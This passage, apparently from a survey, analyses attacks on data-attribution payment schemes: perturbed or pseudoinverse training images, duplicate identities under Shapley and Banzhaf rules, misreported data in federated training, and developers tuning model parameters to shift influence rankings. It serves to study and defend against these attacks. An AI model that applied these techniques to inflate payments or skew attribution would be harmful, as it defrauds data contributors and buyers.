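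With $k=100$, the provider's 100 MNIST images originally filled about one of the 100 paid places for each test image. After the Outlier Attack, they filled more than six, and the provider gained places for 98% of the test images. The effect was less consistent on NanoGPT, where the provider gained places for 39% of the outputs and lost places for 15%.

The results for ResNet-18 are the least convincing. Random edits raised the provider's share by 0.30 percentage points, more than a third of the 0.81 points that the Outlier Attack added. Either random edits also make images score higher or the shares vary about this much from run to run. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to know which.

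A large ratio can also come from a small starting value. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the second-round training set for the MNIST convolutional network to 16,000 images, the Shadow Attack raised the provider's share of the money from 0.02% to 0.62%, which the paper reports as 3,100%. The provider contributed 100 of those images, or 0.63% of the data, so the attack raised its earnings from almost nothing to about the average. Comparing the provider's share of the money with its share of the data is a better way to judge how unfair the outcome is than using the ratio.

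By this measure, the most lopsided result is from a NanoGPT run with 14,116 second-round examples, rather than the 6,274 in the main experiment. The Outlier Attack raised the provider's share of the payments from 0.29% to 2.14%. If the provider supplied 20 examples, as in the main experiment, its final share of the payments was about 15 times its share of the data. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many categories, the provider supplied 100 of the 60,000 training images, or 0.17% of the data. The Shadow Attack raised the provider's share of the payments from 0.09% to 1.81%, about 11 times its share of the data. The Outlier Attack raised the provider's share of the payments to 0.56%.

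Knowing more about the model wouldn't have helped the provider much. With full access to the parameters, the provider reached 2.22% on ResNet-18 and 6.49% on logistic regression, where the Outlier Attack reached 6.31%.

Ordinary precautions by the developer didn't reliably help. Many developers train on randomly cropped or distorted copies of their images as well as the originals. This reduced the provider's final share under the Shadow Attack from 4.77% to 2.09% on logistic regression, but on ResNet-18 the share rose to 7.47%. When the developer paid only for outputs that the model got right, the provider still received between two and eight times its honest share. The choice of attribution method also made little difference. On Digits, the attacks roughly doubled or tripled the provider's share under all three methods.

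### Attacking memorization scores

Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, study a score that needs no test output at all. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang proposed it in 2020 for classifiers. For a training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorization score is

$$\text{mem}(i) \;=\; \Pr_{h \,\text{trained on}\, D}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big] \;-\; \Pr_{h \,\text{trained on}\, D\setminus\{i\}}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

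The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If models classify an image correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training data and 30% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.65. A typical image scores near zero because models classify it correctly even without training on it. The score measures how much removing an example changes its own classification, so it is a form of self-influence.

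Data could be priced by memorization because a few highly memorized examples can matter a lot for how well a model generalizes, and because a data market may not know what the buyer will use the model for. Do and colleagues mention the data markets AWS Data Exchange and Dawex but don't show that either prices data by memorization.

The seller in this study knows even less than Wang and colleagues' provider. In the most effective attack, it replaces each image with its pseudoinverse and keeps the label, without querying a model or knowing what other data the buyer has. An image is a grid of numbers, or matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. The pseudoinverse replaces each nonzero strength with its reciprocal, so patterns with strengths of 10 and 0.1 get strengths of 0.1 and 10, and features that were barely visible now dominate. The seller then rescales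 the result so that a network can process it. For a color image, the seller does all this separately for red, green and blue.

The result looks nothing like a photograph, so this seller isn't limited to small edits. Do and colleagues reply that inspecting large datasets by hand is impractical and that meaningless-looking images sometimes help a model. Both points are fair, but a buyer could still check a sample, and outlier-detection software might catch what the sample misses.

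The seller gained a lot. The next table shows results for VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, with 10, 100 or 1,000 altered images in the training data. It also includes a simpler attack in which the seller swaps in images from an unrelated dataset but keeps the old labels, so pictures of clothing might be labeled as digits. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Score of untouched images | Gain from pseudoinverse (10 / 100 / 1,000 images) | Gain from unrelated images (10 / 100 / 1,000 images) |
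|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 / 0.45 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 / 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

The gain per image shrinks as the seller alters more images. This is probably because pseudoinverse images resemble one another, so a model trained on 999 of them can often classify the thousandth. The total gain still rises with the number of altered images, from about 6 points for ten to about 200 for 1,000 on MNIST.

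A buyer who checks only accuracy would not notice the pseudoinverse images. VGG-11's test accuracy was 76.4% when 1,000 of them made up 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 76.8% without them.

Measuring memorization properly requires training many models, so a market would more likely use a substitute that needs less computation. Do and colleagues tested several, including how sharply the loss curves around an image and how slowly the model learns it. The pseudoinverse attack raised nearly all of them in most settings. On a vision transformer, a more modern kind of image network, trained on ImageNet photographs, the learning-speed score was 0.02 for untouched images and 0.87 for pseudoinverse ones. A related attack on BERT, a language model, numbers the vocabulary from the end instead of the start and replaces each token with the one that now has its number, which turns news stories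 into gibberish. This attack raised the same score from 0.04 to as much as 0.61.

Do and colleagues also tried DeepFool, which finds roughly the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image. Surprisingly, it barely affected any of the scores, although the Outlier Attack succeeded with small edits that also mislead a model. An edit that only just fools one model may not fool the next, which then has nothing to memorize about the image. The Outlier Attack keeps increasing the loss after the model has become less confident in the label, and under the top-$k$ rule a modest rise in score can be enough to reach the top $k$.

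### Accuracy, stability and manipulation

Do and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that if a learning algorithm is accurate enough, a seller can always find examples with high memorization scores. This is reasonable because a model that fits rare cases must respond strongly to single examples, and a seller can supply examples that provoke such a response.

The opposite property is stability, which means that changing one training example barely changes the distribution of results. If leaving out one example changes the probability of any result by at most $\delta$, then no memorization score can exceed $\delta$. The theorem is about using such algorithms to answer a numerical question about a population from a sample of $n$ records, where one record can change the answer by at most $\Delta$. For any $\gamma$ that is above $\delta$ and at least $1/n$, *at least one* of these algorithms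 makes an error of at least $\gamma\Delta n$ with probability at least $\delta/(2\gamma)$.

Suppose the question asks for a proportion, so that $\Delta = 1/n$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, the theorem describes an algorithm whose memorization scores never exceed 0.01 and whose answer is off by 2 percentage points or more at least a quarter of the time.

To prove this, Do and colleagues build an artificial algorithm that splits its data into 50 blocks and publishes each block with a probability of 1%. Whenever the algorithm has published something, at least 2% of the records in the sample appear in a published block, compared with 0% of the records in an infinite population.

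This is weaker than the claim in the text. Showing that every accurate algorithm is open to manipulation would require proving that *every* algorithm with low memorization scores is inaccurate. The theorem gives only one such algorithm, so another could be both accurate and hard to manipulate. The theorem also doesn't cover pseudoinverses, which Do and colleagues chose because the function $1/z$ changes without limit near zero. The evidence for the pseudoinverse attack is entirely experimental.

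### Which kind of manipulation

The definition of a memorization score includes retraining, so Do and colleagues measured the effect of removal directly, using 100 trained models for each scoring run. The pseudoinverse attack is therefore influence gaming. Training on the altered images does change how the model classifies them, but a buyer gains nothing because accuracy stays about the same.

Substituting unrelated images, by contrast, clearly distorts the learning-speed score. When 100 pictures of clothing were substituted into the MNIST digits, this score rose by 0.80 on VGG-11, while the memorization score measured by retraining rose by only 0.02. The model probably failed to learn these images even when they were in its training data, so leaving them out made little difference. The learning-speed score doesn't distinguish examples the model memorized from those it never learned.

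Wang and colleagues didn't retrain without the provider's data, so the kind of manipulation remains uncertain. They had trained the two models needed to calculate the change in removal effect, one with the provider's original examples and one with the edited ones, but they report only compensation shares.

Influence gaming is the more likely explanation for the simpler models. Influence functions are usually accurate for logistic regression, and retraining by Barshan and colleagues suggests that outliers have large effects there. On Digits, payments depended on Data Shapley, which is defined by comparing models trained on different subsets of the data. If the scores follow that definition, the provider's gain can't come from a faulty gradient approximation, though it could partly reflect sampling noise.

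It is unclear whether the higher scores for ResNet-18 and NanoGPT reflect greater influence on the model. TRAK computes scores from a linear approximation to the network, and an edit chosen to raise a gradient-based score may exploit errors in that approximation. If so, a better attribution method could remove part of the gain.

### Larger models

The NanoGPT model in these experiments has about 0.8 million parameters, at most a thousandth as many as the language models that Choe and colleagues scored. The largest training set used to test attacks in which a provider makes small edits had 60,000 images. Neither study tested music, where attribution-based payments are beginning.

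Work on larger models has followed slowly. In November 2026, Keating and colleagues named only two studies with a data provider as the adversary, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues study joint training, which calls for different attacks. Infusion, a 2026 method by Rosser and colleagues, is similar. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes it as using influence functions to choose and alter training examples, but to change the model's behavior rather than to get paid. According to the same paper, influence estimates for large language models can be only weakly related to the effects of real changes to the data. If so, a provider that raises its score on such a model may not raise its removal effect.

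Changing the format of the data may be a promising way to attack larger models. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote sets of questions from five benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia and school mathematics, in seven answer formats each. They compared the training gradients of these sets in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between sets with the same kind of answer but different subjects (1 would mean that the gradients point the same way), and near zero between sets with the same questions but different kinds of answer.

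The effect occurs in real data selection. LESS uses gradient similarity to choose training data for a given purpose. When its target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it picked examples with a letter as the answer 3.7 times as often as random selection would have, although none of the available data came from MMLU.

A provider could try to exploit this by rewriting its material in whatever format users request most. Kim and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and an individual example would gain less than 0.4 suggests, because its gradient is noisier than its set's average gradient. A higher score might also be partly deserved, since data in the same format as a benchmark often improves a model's results on it. Measuring how much of the gain was real would require retraining, which takes far more compute for a model of this size than for NanoGPT.

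## Copying data and misreporting it in shared training

Under some scoring methods, a data provider can also earn more without editing any data, by submitting the same data twice, the second time under a false name. When participants train a model jointly, nobody else sees each participant's data, so a participant can also use different data for scoring than for training, or generate data they never had.

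### Two sellers with identical data

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) give the simplest example of copying. Two sellers, A and B, hold identical data. A model trained on either or both datasets is worth 1, and having no data is worth 0.

Under Data Shapley, A's data earns credit only for what it adds to the empty subset, because any other subset already contains the same data. With two datasets, the empty subset carries half the weight, so A and B get 1/2 each. If A submits a copy under a false name, there are three datasets, and each gets

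$$\phi = \frac{1}{3}\Big[\,(1-0) \;+\; \tfrac12(1-1)+\tfrac12(1-1) \;+\; (1-1)\Big] = \frac13$$

The terms in the bracket cover the empty subset, the two subsets with one other dataset, and the subset with both other datasets. A holds two of the three datasets and receives 2/3, while B drops to 1/3. With nine copies, A would receive 10/11.

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what a dataset adds to each subset of the other data, with every subset weighted equally. Before A copies its data, there are two such subsets, the empty one and the one with the rival's data, so each seller gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Afterwards there are four, and a dataset still adds something only to the empty one, so each dataset gets 1/4. A's two datasets together earn 1/2, the same as before.

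But B's value has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, and the values now add up to only 3/4. If the market divides a fixed sum of money in proportion to the values, A receives (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 of it, the same as under Data Shapley.

The three datasets are identical, so a market without information about who is selling each one has no basis for paying more for one than another. If it pays out the whole pot, each dataset earns a third, and the seller with two gets two thirds. This depends little on the details of either formula. Agarwal and colleagues state the general result that when sellers are anonymous, a market can't both pay out the full pot and be robust to copying.

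### What replication robustness promises

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, call a payment rule replication robust if a player and its copies together never earn more than the player would have earned without copying. The Banzhaf value meets this definition, but Data Shapley doesn't. The definition limits only the copier's total earnings, not a rival's losses or the copier's share of a fixed budget.

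The table shows the results of applying five rules to the two identical sellers. Robust Shapley, a variant from Han and colleagues, gives less weight to small subsets. For the similarity penalty, Agarwal and colleagues multiply each Shapley value by $e^{-\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the dataset's total similarity to all the others and $\lambda$, here 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

| Rule | Each seller before copying | A's total after one copy | B after A copies | A's share of all payments |
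|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2/3 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 2/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody is paid |

A replication-robust rule works if the buyer pays a set price per unit of value and keeps any unspent budget, but not if the buyer scales the payments up to use the whole budget. Compensation shares under a top-k rule have this problem too, since the number of paid places is fixed.

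The penalty also greatly reduces honest sellers' payments. Before anyone copies, A and B together receive only 37% of the pot because their data is alike. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) make this objection in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*. Leave-one-out is even harsher and pays two honest sellers with the same data nothing. It does deter copying, because a seller who submits unique data twice makes each copy dispensable and reduces their own score to zero.

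When sellers' data differs, Han and colleagues' proofs assume that data adds less to a larger collection than to a smaller one, and that a copy adds nothing to a collection that already contains the original. In one of their examples, a seller's data adds 3 on its own, 2 on average to one rival's data, and 1 to the data of both rivals. Data Shapley weights these three values equally and gives the seller 2. If the seller also submits one copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the seller's total rises to 7/3.

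The Shapley value can also be computed by adding the datasets in random order, crediting each with the value it adds to those already present, and averaging over the orders. The player now has two copies and gets credit for whichever is added first. Copying helps because the first of two copies tends to be added earlier than a single dataset would be, when fewer competing datasets are present. Each further copy helps a little less, and the player's total approaches 3, the value of their data on its own.

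Under the Banzhaf value, $k$ copies multiply the player's total by $(k+1)/2^k$. One copy changes nothing, two cut the total to three quarters, and three cut it to half. If a slightly altered copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of any collection that contains another version of it, altering the copies raises the player's total by at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ compared with exact copies.

Han and colleagues also tested these rules with neural networks on forest-cover records and two sets of photographs. The copier's percentage of all payments rose under Data Shapley, while the Banzhaf value and Robust Shapley resisted the manipulation. They plot percentages because, they say, these follow the same trend as the actual payments. That may be true of their datasets, but with the two identical sellers, the Banzhaf payment stays flat while the percentage rises.

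The assumption that copies add nothing is also sometimes wrong. In the earlier model that averages nine 0s and one provider's 1, submitting the 1 twice raises the mean from 0.10 to 0.18. Because the provider has changed the model, this is influence gaming and not just rule gaming. Classifiers seem less sensitive to copying. Ohrimenko and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits from ten parties, each with 1,000 images of one digit, and let one party copy its images up to 50 times. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, although copying the 4s made the models a little worse at recognizing 0s.

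### Charging every identity a fee

Ohrimenko and colleagues keep the Shapley value but make copies expensive. In their market, everyone who sells data must also buy the resulting model, at a price proportional to how much that model outperforms one trained on the buyer's own data alone. These payments fund the payouts to sellers. A party that adds a false second identity receives a second payout but must also make a second payment.

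Suppose two hospitals can each reach 80% accuracy alone and 90% together, and each percentage point of improvement costs one dollar. Each hospital pays $10, and they split the $20 pot equally, so each gets its $10 back. If one of them registers twice with the same data, three identities pay $10 each and the pot is $30. Ohrimenko and colleagues divide the pot using a Shapley value that counts both the accuracy of a group's model and each member's improvement. The two copies receive 58% of the pot, or $17.50. The copier has paid $20, so it loses $2.50, which goes to the honest hospital.

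This market pays out everything it takes in. That is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' impossibility result because the total isn't fixed, and each copy adds money to it. The market is designed so that copying won't raise the copier's payment *after fees*.

The proof covers a single copy. It assumes that a party's data is worth more when the other parties bring more data, which is the opposite of what Han and colleagues assume. Ohrimenko and colleagues say this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the hospital example works without it. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an honest party held 0s and 8s, while another party held 2s and 8s and created up to four copies of itself. The copies' combined share grew with their number when the Shapley value used accuracy alone, but stayed equal to the honest party's share with the new measure.

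Hospitals may well want the model they help to train, but most songwriters don't want to buy a music generator, so this scheme doesn't suit royalties. A market that verifies its sellers' identities can more simply treat everything from one seller as a single dataset. A's copy then adds nothing, and A and B go back to 1/2 each.

### Changing the data after training

Treating each participant's data as one unit also helps against an attack by a participant with only one identity. In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider joint training by several companies, called clients. Each client's data comes in blocks, such as apartment listings from different regions. To compute Shapley values for the blocks, a server asks the clients to retrain the model on many subsets of them. The server can't see the data, so a client can train on data other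 than the blocks the server requested.

The attack works on any linear score. Linear means that if one adds two measures of performance together, the score under the sum is the sum of the scores. Take a measure $\delta_S$ that gives 1 to a model trained on exactly the subset $S$ and 0 to every other model. Any performance measure $v$ is a sum of such pieces, each multiplied by $v(S)$, so client $i$'s score must be

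$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

where $\beta_i(S)$ is the client's score under $\delta_S$. These weights depend only on the scoring method and on who owns which blocks, so a client can work them out in advance. Where its weight is positive, it wants the retrained model to do well, and where its weight is negative, it wants the model to fail.

Suppose client A has two blocks, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and client B has one block, $b$. Adding up the Shapley values of A's blocks gives

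$$\phi_A = \tfrac23 v(a_1a_2b) + \tfrac13 v(a_1a_2) + \tfrac16 v(a_1) + \tfrac16 v(a_2) - \tfrac16 v(a_1b) - \tfrac16 v(a_2b) - \tfrac13 v(b)$$

A's weight is positive when A owns more than two thirds of the subset, its usual share, and negative when it owns less. If performance is 0.3 with any one block, 0.5 with any two and 0.6 with all three, honest scoring gives A 0.4 and B 0.2.

A can't change the final model, which already exists, or the model trained on $b$ alone. But when the server requests a model trained on $a_1$ or $a_2$ alone, A secretly uses both blocks, which raises performance from 0.3 to 0.5. The two increases, each weighted by 1/6, add 0.07 to A's score. When the server requests a model trained on one of A's blocks together with $b$, A corrupts its own data to lower performance from 0.5 to, say, 0.1, which adds another 0.13. A's score is now 0.6, which is all of the credit,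 and B's is zero.

This distorts only the scores. The model in use is the one honest scoring would have assessed, and A's real contribution to it hasn't changed.

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack in three settings, each with three clients and 11 or 12 blocks. Regional rental companies predicted rents from listings in different places, finance companies held different information about the same bank customers, and medical institutions predicted diabetes from different patients and different tests. The table shows the increase in the attacker's score.

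| Scoring method | Rental companies | Finance companies | Medical institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the medical institutions, the attack on Data Shapley cut the other two clients' combined score by 106%, to below zero. The Banzhaf value, which protects a buyer against copying if prices are fixed, did worse here than Data Shapley in two of the three settings. Beta Shapley, a variant that weights subset sizes unequally, did much better, but the attack still succeeded against it when the clients held the same kind of information.

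The paper describes the largest gain for leave-one-out as four orders of magnitude, which fits the percentage increase of 53,265% but not the ratio. The score became about 534 times as large, or nearly three orders of magnitude. It started at only about 0.004 because the remaining blocks almost make up for any missing one. To make a block look indispensable, the attacker only has to corrupt its other blocks whenever the server leaves that one out.

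The attack can also harm the next model if the server uses the scores to choose data. When the server kept only the two blocks with the highest Shapley values for the rental model, the attack reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 83.5%.

### Truth-Shapley and its assumptions

Truth-Shapley, Zheng and colleagues' remedy, first computes Shapley values for whole clients, so it never needs a model trained on only part of a client's data. In the example,

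$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(a_1a_2) - 0\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(a_1a_2b) - v(b)\big] = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4$$

A can influence only the retraining on $a_1$ and $a_2$ together. The weight there is positive, so A wants that model to be as good as possible. A second Shapley calculation then divides A's 0.4 between its two blocks. A could still misreport at this stage, but that would only move credit between its blocks.

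Zheng and colleagues prove that a linear score removes a client's incentive to misreport only if it does not depend on the performance of any model trained on only part of that client's data. When a model is trained on all of a client's data, better performance must also never lower that client's score or raise the combined score of the others. Truth-Shapley is the only rule that meets these conditions, distributes the full value and keeps the usual Shapley fairness properties, both between clients and among each client's blocks of data.

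The guarantee requires each client to believe that submitting its full, real data would produce at least as good a model as submitting anything else, given what it expects the others to report. Honesty is then the client's best choice on average, though not necessarily for every set of reports the others might submit. Zheng and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for a client that also wants to sabotage the model.

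Truth-Shapley also requires that no client use a false identity. If every client has a single block, Truth-Shapley is the same as ordinary Data Shapley, so a seller with a false second identity gets 2/3 in the first example of this section. Exact computation also requires many retrainings, and the number doubles with each added client and with each block added to the client that has the most blocks.

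### Generating the missing data

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the participant with the synthetic images cheats during training. Each of the ten participants has about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. In every round, a server sends out the shared model, and each participant trains it a little on its own images and returns an update. The server then averages the updates. Each participant's score, the federated Shapley value, adds up how much its update improves the model in each round.

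The cheat's generator, trained in advance on similar images, turns a short list of numbers $z$ into pictures. The cheat adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \big[1-\cos(g_z, g^\dagger)\big] + \big|\,\|g_z\|-\|g^\dagger\|\,\big| + \ell_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the training gradient of the generated images, $g^\dagger$ is a reference direction, and $\ell_z$ is the shared model's loss on the generated images. The first term makes these images move the model in the direction it is already going, the second keeps the size of that movement normal, and the third keeps the images recognizable as their classes. The participant trains on real and generated images together and sends the result. In the next round it starts from the previous $z$, so the generated images change along with the model.

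Gao and colleagues are a little unclear about how much the cheat has to know. Their threat model gives it no access to the other participants' updates and lets it take $g^\dagger$ from the last change in the shared model. Yet they also say they set $g^\dagger$ to the median of the honest updates in the current round, which a real participant couldn't see.

The table shows the cheat's share of the credit, its rank among the ten participants, and the model's accuracy, first without the attack and then with it. The cheat is always the participant that ranked last in the honest run.

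| Dataset | Network | Share of credit | Rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.5% → 16.8% | 10 → 2 | 76.75% → 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.0% → 7.6% | 10 → 6 | 70.12% → 77.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.0% → 11.6% | 10 → 4 | 71.57% → 69.66% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.0% → 7.4% | 10 → 6 | 73.11% → 72.23% |
| FashionMNIST | Wide ResNet | 0.0% → 8.9% | 10 → 7 | 64.45% → 60.07% |
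| FashionMNIST | VGG-16 | 0.0% → 10.7% | 10 → 5 | 73.19% → 69.62% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.0% → 9.3% | 10 → 6 | 84.11% → 81.20% |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.0% → 9.5% | 10 → 7 | 75.67% → 77.74% |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 0.0% → 12.6% | 10 → 6 | 83.52% → 81.13% |

An equal split would give each participant 10%, so the attack mostly turns the worst participant into an average one. The exception is CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where the attacker ranks second.

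Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest score from everyone's before computing shares, so the last participant in the table should get 0% even if it contributed something. The 5.5% for a participant in last place is therefore hard to explain. Some of the rise is probably also luck, because a participant picked for coming last in one run will tend to do better in another even if it does nothing different. On FashionMNIST with ResNet-18, mislabeling its images moved the same participant up to seventh. On SVHN with Wide ResNet, random noise also moved it to seventh, the same rank as the attack, but with a share of 3.4% compared with the attack's 9.5%.

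Gao and colleagues varied which participant cheated and found that high-ranking participants gained little from cheating. Using more generated images steadily raised the cheater's share, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Credit when the model gets better or worse

Gao and colleagues summarize the attack as leaving accuracy "nearly unchanged", which is generous given the figures in the table.

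Only the cheat's contribution differs between the two runs, so the change in accuracy is, apart from noise, the change in its removal effect. On CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNet, both the removal effect and the share of credit rose, so the participant received more credit by contributing more. On FashionMNIST with the same network, its removal effect fell by 4.4 points while its share rose from zero to 8.9%. The score and the removal effect moved in opposite directions in six of the nine settings, which looks like score distortion.

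One possible reason is that the federated Shapley value credits each update for its immediate effect, and an update that helps in its own round can still lead to a worse final model. Shares are also relative, so a cheating participant's share can rise when the others' scores fall. Gao and colleagues' leave-one-out check also favored the cheating participant, but it covers only one combination of dataset and network. The accuracy figures have no error bars, so a change of a point or two may be chance.

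The participant who added seven points may or may not have manipulated anything, depending on whether the agreement allowed generated data. In the participant's favor, its generator learned from images outside the project, so the participant contributed information that the others may have lacked.

But one of Gao and colleagues' examples is a group of hospitals that pays each member for improving the detection of rare conditions, and such a group would have good reason to forbid generated data. A hospital that has never seen a patient with one of these conditions could generate scans and collect part of the money meant for hospitals that have. Even if the scans improved detection, the group could have generated them itself without paying a member.

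Another of the paper's experiments suggests that much of the credit doesn't depend on new data. A participant that aligned its update with the reference direction and gave it a normal size, but generated no pictures, rose from tenth place to seventh with a share of 10.5%. The full attack reached fourth place with 16.3%. By this comparison, a cheat can get nearly two thirds of the full attack's share by imitating the other participants' progress.

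### Other attacks and a failed defense

Gao and colleagues also adapted Wang and colleagues' Shadow and Outlier attacks, which edit individual training examples, to joint training. A participant that started in last place finished sixth with the Shadow Attack (a share of 11.3%), eighth with the Outlier Attack (8.0%), and fourth with the generated pictures (15.5%). A participant that started second fell to third and fifth with the two older attacks but rose to first with the generated pictures.

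Gao and colleagues explain that the federated score measures a whole update's effect on performance, so a few surprising examples are averaged out. This is plausible, and accuracy was also lowest with the Outlier Attack in every comparison, between 67% and 69%. But Wang and colleagues designed their attacks for a different kind of score, and versions tuned for this one might work better.

The only defense in the study is trimming, in which the server discards updates that lie far from the rest. Gao and colleagues counted a participant as caught in each round where the server discarded its update. Trimming caught the cheating participant in 0% to 2% of rounds, while picking one of the ten participants at random would catch it 10% of the time. At most 2% of the discarded updates came from the cheating participant.

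The worse-than-chance result makes sense because the attack gives its updates a typical direction and size, and pulls them back toward the honest updates if they stray too far. Honest participants with unusual data don't adjust their updates this way, so a server that trims outliers is more likely to discard their updates than the attacker's.

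## Manipulation by the developer who trains the model

A developer can change attribution scores without changing anyone's data. Attribution methods compute the scores from the trained model, and the same data can produce many models that work about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. These models can differ in which training examples matter most, so a developer who chooses between them also affects who gets paid.

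Chance alone produces such differences. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks with nearly identical performance can rely on different input features, and that random starting parameters cause more of this variation than the other random factors it studied. Panda and colleagues found that changing only the order of the data changed the training examples that influence functions and TRAK identified as influential.

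Removal effects also vary between training runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained small image classifiers with one image removed at a time, using ten random starting points, and tested whether each removal effect differed from zero. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the average p-value was 0.69, far above the usual 0.05 threshold, so training noise typically hid any effect the image had.

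The developer also decides when to stop training and how large to make the model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, showed in a toy model that one example's influence on another can change sign during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared example rankings from four language models. The two that agreed most, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, are different sizes of the same model and shared only 41.5% of their top examples.

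A developer can adjust a single model's parameters until the scores are what the developer wants, instead of training many models and keeping the one that leads to the lowest payments.

### Lifting a chosen example to the top

Yadav and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this approach in 2024, later published under the new title *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026). In their payment scenario, the developer colludes with a seller who wants a particular example to rank among the top $k$, and cheats only in choosing the model's parameters.

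Let $\theta^\star$ be the honest parameters, and let $\mathcal{I}_{\theta'}(z)$ be the influence of example $z$ on the whole test set, calculated at the manipulated parameters $\theta'$. The attack looks for

$$\min_{\theta':\;\|\theta'-\theta^\star\|\le C}\;\; -\,\mathcal{I}_{\theta'}(z_{\text{target}}) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\mathcal{I}_{\theta'}(z)$$

where $S$ contains the examples that currently score higher than the target. The first term pushes the target's score up, and the second pushes down the average score of everything above it. The radius $C$ limits how far the parameters can move, which is meant to keep the model about as accurate as before. A larger $C$ makes the attack more successful but costs more accuracy.

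The second term matters because moving the parameters changes every example's score, and the target's rank doesn't improve if the other scores rise with it. For $k=10$ on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, maximizing the target's score alone worked for 64% of targets. Also lowering the scores of the current top ten raised this to 74%, and lowering the scores of all examples ranked above the target raised it to 88%.

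The calculation is harder than it looks, because the attack has to differentiate a formula that contains an inverse Hessian. Write a score as $a^\top H^{-1} b$, where $a$ and $b$ are gradients. If the attacker computes $u_1 = H^{-1}a$ and $u_2 = H^{-1}b$ once per step and then holds them fixed, the derivative is

$$\nabla\big(a^\top H^{-1} b\big) = (\nabla a)^\top u_2 + u_1^\top(\nabla b) - u_1^\top(\nabla H)\,u_2$$

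and nothing on the right requires differentiating an inverse. With this rewriting, the attack on a model with 206,000 parameters took 7 GB of graphics memory. The direct calculation didn't fit in 12 GB.

Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on linear classifiers that learned to sort images from 2,048 numbers per image. ResNet-50, a network already trained on other photographs, computed those numbers. For each of three datasets, the researchers picked 50 random training images that weren't already in the top $k$ and attacked them one at a time, with five starting points for each attack.

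| Dataset | Training images | Honest accuracy | Reached first place, losing at most 3 points of accuracy | Reached first place, any loss of accuracy | Reached the top 300, losing at most 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% (5.7 points lost) | 76% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% (5.4 points lost) | 88% |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% (3.8 points lost) | 74% |

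So the attack could usually take a random image and make it the highest-scoring one in the whole training set. With only 50 targets, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. (85% of 50 isn't a whole number, so Caltech-101 may have had a different number of targets.)

Yadav and colleagues overstate the similarity between the manipulated and honest models when they call them indistinguishable by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 3-point loss in accuracy raises the error rate from 10.2% to 13.2%, nearly a third more mistakes. A buyer who never sees the honest model would have nothing to compare this with, but a developer that competes on accuracy might not accept the loss.

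A more obvious attack, giving the target extra weight in training, works badly. Yadav and colleagues tried it to make the model depend more on the target, but it never lifted a target to first place. On the Pet dataset, it could lift every target into the top 300, but only by cutting the model's accuracy from 92.2% to about 5%.

Images that originally ranked near the top or bottom were the easiest to move up the ranking, because their scores respond most strongly to changes in the model's parameters. A cheating developer can therefore promote images from the bottom of the ranking as well as those already near the top.

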